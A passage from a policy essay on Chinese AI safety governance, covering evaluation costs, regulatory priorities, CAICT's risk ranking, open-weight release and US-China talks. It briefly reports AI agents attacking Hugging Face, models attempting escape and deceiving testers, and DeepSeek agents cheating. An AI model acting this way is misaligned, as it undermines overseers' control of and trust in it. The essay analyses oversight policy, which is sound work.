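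### What a test costs beside a training run

Running a model takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six basic operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) the model learns from. Running the finished model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. The number of parameters cancels out, so the cost of testing as a share of training is roughly:

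test tokens ÷ (3 × training tokens)

Suppose a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, then tests it as an agent on 1,000 long tasks. With five attempts per task and 2 million tokens per attempt, the tests use 10 billion tokens. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the tests would need 10 billion ÷ 90 trillion, or about 0.011%, of the computation used for training. Tests usually use chips less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency, the share would be only about 0.1%.

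These figures are invented, but they assume a generous set of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute used only 70 tasks, with five attempts at each, for its main comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. A hundred full attempts on one of its simulated networks with GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600 at the institute's estimated prices. Concordia AI is a small organisation, yet it publishes scores for 47 models in five areas of risk.

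Some safety work needs a lot of computing power. A company has to retrain a copy of an open-weight model to find out what the model can do without its refusals. Researchers comparing ways to make a model safer may have to train many versions of it. Chip controls could plausibly hold back this research, especially at start-ups.

Export controls can also take up engineers' time. Graylin reports that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and that adapting models to Chinese chips takes considerable work. Engineers doing that work have less time for safety tests. This is a more convincing argument that controls hinder safety work than a simple lack of chips, though Graylin's contacts don't seem to have made it.

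More chips wouldn't necessarily lead to more safety testing, because a company racing to catch up may use them to train a bigger model. Graylin already calls the chip shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis", since leading labs train on advanced Nvidia chips through partners abroad. His co-author Triolo expects Chinese developers to have more computing power by the end of 2026, from both foreign and Chinese chips. If a lack of computing power was the main obstacle to safety testing, testing should increase too.

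### Companies that can afford to publish

If lack of money were the main reason Chinese companies publish little about safety, the richest ones should publish the most. Some evidence supports this. Labenz had the impression that big companies such as Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent took safety more seriously than start-ups, perhaps because they could afford to or had more to lose. He also cites Concordia AI's finding that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation with at least one model.

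But Alibaba, which is far richer than Zhipu, scored almost the same in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index. SemiAnalysis also counted few published safety results from nine developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu.

These companies already employ people to test models. Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that the government's required tests take many employee hours, mostly on political and social content. Specialists in political content can't simply switch to testing for severe risks, which takes other skills. But a company that can organise thousands of content questions could hire a few biologists and hacking experts, or pay a firm like NetEase.

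A lack of resources is an even weaker explanation for companies not publishing results they already have. Colville writes that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests, but adding a table of results to a technical report takes almost no resources. Zhipu says it has its models tested for dangerous capabilities, yet it published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. It did publish them for GLM-5.3, where they helped promote the model.

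DeepSeek may be a different case. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports a rumour that the company privately tests for dangerous capabilities, but puts the chance that it does so to the highest current standard at less than one in five. If it doesn't meet that standard, a small staff could be part of the reason.

According to The News International, ByteDance's Seed has promised its new safety team computing power and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its most advanced models. If Seed keeps that promise, a shortage of money or chips won't explain a failure to publish dangerous-capability results with its next major model.

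## How regulators and companies rank the risks

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can afford to test their models for severe risks and publish the results. If they seldom do so, it may be because they and their regulators have other priorities. Observers who talk to Chinese officials and developers give several accounts of these priorities, but each explains only part of the gap between attention to safety and practice. For example, a belief that runaway AI is far off can't explain why a company doesn't check whether its model could help someone make a pathogen today.

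### Safety as compliance

The leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as an obligation to the government rather than a research priority, according to Graylin and colleagues. Graylin writes that labs follow the state's rules and already find them burdensome. His contacts near the regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. He found little attention to chemical and biological weapons. If he is right, companies test for what the rules require, and the rules mostly concern content.

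Many companies know these rules well because they helped write them. China Media Project found that 10 of the 17 companies that signed the AIIA's safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the content standards that took effect in November 2025.

Compliance doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because companies that face the same rules behave somewhat differently, and some have done more about severe risks without any known rule requiring it. Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek described how its agents cheat. Graylin had his conversations before Zhipu's delay, so some of his contacts may have changed their minds since. But both companies also had business reasons to act, and neither step concerned biological weapons, where a company gains little by acting before anyone asks. Compliance seems to explain the most about how companies handle risks they have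 no other reason to manage.

Triolo, writing in the same publication, saw much more change in Shanghai than Graylin did. He reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". He thinks China has largely settled the question of whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. But most of his evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other evaluators, while Graylin was describing companies that sell models. Both may be right, because the evaluators have no known power over the companies.

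Graylin's account is encouraging in one respect, because companies that do what the rules require would probably test for severe risks if a rule required it. It is harder to explain why officials haven't written such a rule.

### CAICT's ranking

One possible answer is that officials think loss of control is a long way off. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published a 58-page report on AI safety on November 24, 2025. Its four authors came from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the police ministry, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, so it probably reflects more than one office's opinion. Concordia AI describes how CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity:

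| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Technological maturity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harms that current systems already cause | High | High | Already present | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Self-aware AGI and loss of control | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |
| Harms from uses still at the trial stage, or with limited reach | Limited | Not stated | Low for trial-stage uses | Low |

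CAICT gives no specific examples of high-priority risks and doesn't quantify its judgments, although the ranking depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose data leaks from chatbots cost China 10 billion yuan every year, and a loss of control would cost 100 trillion yuan. Loss of control would then have the larger expected cost if its annual probability were above 1 in 10,000 (10 billion ÷ 100 trillion). Anyone who ranks data leaks higher must think the probability is lower than that, or that regulators can't yet do anything useful about loss of control.

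CAICT also seems to count technological immaturity twice when it ranks loss of control. It treats the risk as unlikely in the near term largely because the technology is immature, then lowers its priority again for the same reason. Waiting also has a drawback, because if a standard takes two years to write, officials need to start two years before they expect to need it. CAICT partly accepts this, since it calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

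The report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This surprised Concordia AI, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed their importance. The omission can't be because the risk is far off, since a terrorist could misuse a model that is nowhere near AGI. CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had included questions about a model's desire for power and its "inclination for anti-humanity", but ChinAI found that the published updates had since narrowed in scope.

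If officials neglect loss of control because it seems remote, their concern should grow when it seems closer. Their concern did grow in 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, TC260 listed attempts to escape and to deceive testers among the present defects of models, and a CAICT safety official called for independent tests of highly autonomous models before release. CAICT's November 2025 ranking may therefore be out of date. CAICT has published a safety report every year since 2023, so the next one should show whether the ranking has changed.

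Even in 2025, not all Chinese experts accepted the low ranking. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote that China can't develop AI first and regulate it later. He wants the State Council to have legal power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But he admitted that Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether China needs a general AI law.

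The same month, experts working for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments and deployments. Zeng Yi led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. But the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, which suggests the experts were well ahead of the politicians.

### When companies expect self-improving AI

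Chinese companies may also expect the most dangerous stage of AI later than American companies do. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) points to recursive self-improvement, where developers use AI systems to build better ones, a loop that some people fear could speed up until humans no longer control it. According to Chan, American leaders think this could happen soon, while Chinese companies, which have less computing power and make slower progress, think it is still a long way off. Chinese policymakers seem to agree with the companies, and concentrate on securing supply chains and getting people to use AI.

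Some Chinese founders describe themselves as far behind. The Jamestown Foundation, citing a text it found on GitHub, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as telling investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which left it two years behind. Zhipu's Tang Jie said in January that the gap might not have narrowed at all. The four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for their Chinese counterparts.

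Graylin also noticed a difference in goals. Chinese labs tend to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term aim among several.

A Chinese company that expects to trail the Americans has some reason to wait. American labs will probably face the worst problems first, and the Chinese company can learn from their mistakes. But this works only if the Americans disclose what went wrong and the Chinese company is far enough behind to act on it. A two-year lag might be enough, but by other measures the gap is much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. A developer six months behind will soon have a model like the ones causing trouble in America now.

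The evidence for these beliefs is also rather thin. Chan doesn't quote a forecast from any Chinese company in his essay. Founders who want investment or chips have a reason to say they are short of computing power, and a founder who privately expected self-improving AI in 2028 might not tell investors.

Chan's explanation accounts for the neglect of loss of control better than the neglect of misuse, because a criminal doesn't need a self-improving model, only one that is good enough at hacking or biology. Companies and officials have paid more attention to hacking. Chan writes that Anthropic's Mythos model quickly made the Chinese aware of the danger to national security, and that the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks could now threaten critical infrastructure. An American security company had also built an experimental tool that could rapidly break into accounts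 on WeChat, which has 1.4 billion monthly users.

If how careful Chinese companies are depends mostly on their expectations about timing, they should become more careful as they catch up or as their own models start to speed up their research. If a company reached that point and still ran no tests for loss of control, something other than timing would have to explain it.

Trying to catch up also makes it harder to slow down for safety. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that China gives more weight to development than to risk, both in what officials say and in what they do. A company trying to overtake a rival will find it hard to hold a finished model for a month of tests, even if it takes the risks seriously.

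### Why companies and the state want open weights

Companies that release their models openly have even more to lose from delay. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open release after DeepSeek released R1. Its product director, Li Zixuan, said a company can become famous by giving a model away, then earn money from customers who run it on the company's servers. "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it," he said. He also thought Chinese companies could enter the American market only with open models, because customers there don't trust them with their data.

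Graylin reports that text models earn hardly any money in China, though people do pay for AI video, so labs increasingly depend on demand from abroad. DeepSeek, by contrast, is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Its value rests on its fame as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it, so holding back a popular open model could make the company less valuable.

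The state has its own reasons to favor the release of model weights. Once a model's weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to it, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run the model on their own machines, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

Open models also support China's diplomacy. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Xi promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Singapore built a model for its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. About 70% of derivative models on Hugging Face now start from a Chinese one, according to the Trivium China Podcast. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will come to accept Chinese technical standards. He calls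 this "using technology to carry rules".

These motives help explain why a company would rather release a model now than next month, but not why it publishes no test results. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed but, like its open rivals, isn't known to have published dangerous-capability results for a flagship. Zhipu's case also suggests that a short delay costs less than one might think, since paying customers could use GLM-5.3 in the meantime.

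A senior engineer at Zhipu gave Jamestown another reason not to worry. He said the most advanced models are so large that few people could run them at a scale that threatened China, and that the United States could but already has stronger models. But a criminal doesn't need that scale. A full attempt to attack a simulated network with DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost the British institute little more than a dollar. The engineer also considered only China's security, but an attack could target a hospital in another country, such as Brazil.

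Beijing's commitment to openness has limits. On July 17, Xi told the Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Earlier that month, according to The Wire China, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The most restrictive option was to bar public release. Officials at those meetings also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law, which seems aimed more at protecting valuable technology than at protecting the public.

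Chinese scholars have proposed limits that depend more directly on how dangerous a model is. Huang Li would forbid the open release of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. GLM-5.3 would presumably be barred because of the second risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggests three levels, with simple registration for basic models, a security assessment for the most advanced ones, and little or no open release for technology central to national security.

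If the state adopted something like Huang's list, companies would have to test for those dangers to know what they could release. But if it restricted only the best-performing models, companies could comply without learning whether a model was dangerous. The Wire China adds that without reliable tests, officials will sometimes misjudge which models to restrict, and an open model they allow by mistake will spread worldwide.

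Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the advisory firm Trivium China, thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open weights. Based on how China handled COVID-19, she expects it would close itself off and not share what had happened.

### Beijing's answer to the call for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He predicted that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers slowed down, and said that setting a global pace would require cooperation with China. But his proposal would also require China to accept staying behind. He wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and asked the United States to keep its limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times' *China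 bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026)).

The foreign ministry rejected the essay two days later. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The same remark refers to "spreading threat narratives" in Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity*. "Fear-mongering" could mean that Guo considered warnings about AI exaggerated, while "threat narratives" suggests that he objected to the description of China as a threat. The reporter's question had mentioned both subjects. The second reading is more likely because, around the same time, Guo also called for measures to keep AI from getting out of control.

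State media were harsher. An editorial in Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China, and an article in China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". The timing hurt the essay's reception, because a few days earlier the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models.

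This suspicion predated the essay. In April, State Security Minister Chen Yixin had named great-power competition over technology as one of six kinds of threat to China, alongside terrorism and espionage (Trivium China, *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape*, 2026).

Schaefer thinks that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. The events that followed support her view. Later that month, during Xi's state visit to the United States, the two governments agreed on the AI dialogue and the incident channel (Xinhua's *Urgent*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Xi asked Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump told the same gathering that America opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping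 aos EUA para manter a IA*).

The American government had also refused a slowdown. Trump responded to the calls in September by saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". So Beijing's refusal is not good evidence that it cares less about safety than Washington does.

One objection to Schaefer's reading is that China's complaint about containment may be a convenient excuse. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down if it doesn't think a crisis is close and wants to catch up. On his account, Beijing would also have turned down a fairer proposal. Proposing a slowdown together with looser chip controls could test the two explanations. China should be interested if fear of containment is the main obstacle, but if it mainly wants to catch up, it might take the chips and still refuse to slow down.

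An opinion article in The Straits Times, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, argues that Beijing wants an equal part in setting standards. Similarly, several people Graylin met brought up, unprompted, an international standard for testing AI safety, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. They doubted that the United States would honour an agreement but were willing to cooperate.

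Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Afterwards he announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That agreement would not require companies to test commercial models.

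Distrust of America can explain why China rejects a slowdown or foreign inspectors, but it doesn't explain well why Chinese companies leave safety work undone at home. Alibaba could test whether its next model would help someone make biological weapons, and the CAC could require it to, without giving Anthropic or Washington any advantage. Publishing the results might reveal a little about the model's abilities, but Chinese companies already publish many scores showing how capable their models are.

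### Could regulators demand more?

Chinese regulators enforce some of the world's most demanding rules on model outputs. Before a public launch, a company must filter its training data, follow standard methods for labelling data, and test its model on the official question bank in every language the service supports. Since the CAC can require all this to keep criticism of the Party out of chatbot answers, it could also require tests for hacking, biological risks and escape from human control.

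The standards system can move quickly too. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after it published the second edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework. They expect China to turn voluntary guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does.

Severe risks are harder to test for than banned content. Officials know which answers about Taiwan they will accept, so a content test has a clear pass mark. Nobody can say with the same confidence how many hacking puzzles a model may solve before it is too dangerous to release. A low score may also mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Sheehan and Singer call this kind of measurement immature everywhere, and think China's system for testing frontier risks lags behind America's.

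This is a good reason not to ban every model above a fixed score, but a weaker one for requiring nothing. Regulators could require developers to run a set of tests and report their methods and results to the CAC, then set the pass marks later. The Shanghai laboratory already runs such tests, so officials wouldn't have to invent them. The results would also help regulators set better thresholds.

The burden on companies may explain part of the restraint. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and wrote another part of the Shanghai report, says the State Council has told regulators to make narrow rules and avoid discouraging well-meant innovation. Developers already complain about the existing tests. An official who added more tests would be blamed if a Chinese company fell behind, but nobody would see a disaster the tests had prevented. Regulators therefore seem to have left out the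 rule more because of their priorities than because they couldn't enforce it.

### Are the concerns converging?

In 2024 Sheehan saw "mounting evidence" that China shares Western concerns about extreme risks. He traced these concerns from scientists to the Third Plenum's promise of AI oversight. Gao Wen, for example, had co-written a 2021 paper arguing that without countermeasures, an AI system that kept improving itself would inevitably lead to catastrophe. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark went further, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us."

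China Media Project calls this an "imagined convergence". To see what companies must do in practice, it examined sample test questions that one of the main bodies behind the content standards helped create. The questions treat support for human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. Zhipu often sends people to international AI safety meetings, but its model answered one of these questions by saying that there is no such thing as a democratisation process in Taiwan.

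China Media Project's deeper objection is that some of what China calls safety may add to the danger. Some Western safety researchers count AI that helps a government manipulate information and public opinion as a catastrophic risk. If they are right, foreigners who praise convergence may help legitimize practices that increase that risk.

Much of this evidence shows that content control comes first. Sheehan doesn't deny this, and he and Singer wrote in 2025 that the Party's emphasis on content is unlikely to change. But a government can censor chatbots and also fear that AI will escape human control. The Party has its own reason for that fear, because it wouldn't control a system that no human controls. China Media Project made its argument in 2025, before Xi spoke of loss of control and before TC260 listed escape attempts among models' current defects.

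Elmgren and colleagues found that Chinese promises and test methods had moved closer to foreign ones. But they saw little action to reduce severe risks, and judged that China gave safety a lower priority than growth. According to the Carnegie Endowment, after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, China relied more on AI for economic growth and also began to talk more concretely about catastrophe.

Elmgren and colleagues cited as evidence DeepSeek's absence from the second round of safety commitments in July 2025. A reader replied under the article that the second text was only a plan for further work, that no company had yet signed it, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed that month how they had carried out the first round. If so, DeepSeek's absence is not evidence of its priorities.

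People who use the same term for a risk may mean different things by it. Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026). Writers generally use it for any situation in which people lack control, so its meaning depends on what each writer thinks control requires. Chinese and American experts have been working on shared terms in unofficial meetings, where they also discuss cyberattacks and biological risks. In spring 2026, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren described in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) a trip to China to make "the American case" on loss of control to hosts they evidently thought still needed some persuading.

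Sheehan and Clark are mostly describing what people worry about, Elmgren and colleagues how they test and what they promise, and China Media Project what the rules require. All of them can be largely right about their own subject. They would disagree about whether the worry will lead to requirements that cost Chinese companies something, and future decisions can test that:

| What to watch | Sign that severe risks now matter | Sign that older priorities still decide |
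|---|---|---|
| The mandatory standard on agents | A test for escape or self-copying that a product can fail | Only permissions, data leaks and content |
| The CAC's review before launch | Required tests for hacking and biology | The same question bank |
| CAICT's next ranking | Loss of control moves up and biological weapons appear | Neither changes |
| Export licences for models | A licence depends on tests of dangerous abilities | It depends only on size and performance |
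| CnAISDA | It starts testing or advising on Chinese models before release | It continues to work mainly abroad |
| Company pledges | Signatories publish results and safety frameworks | More signatures, few results |

Of these signs, a standard that a popular product fails would be much better evidence than a changed CAICT ranking or a new company pledge, because somebody would lose money. CAICT can change a ranking without anyone losing money, and a company can sign a pledge quickly.

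The most revealing case would be a model that gives every approved answer about Taiwan but also gives a novice useful advice on making a pathogen. If the CAC blocked its launch, China Media Project would have to concede that safety now means more than political control. If the CAC knew about the problem and approved the model anyway, Sheehan and Clark would have to explain why a shared concern didn't affect the decision. At present, the CAC might approve such a model without knowing about the problem, because its review doesn't require testing for it.
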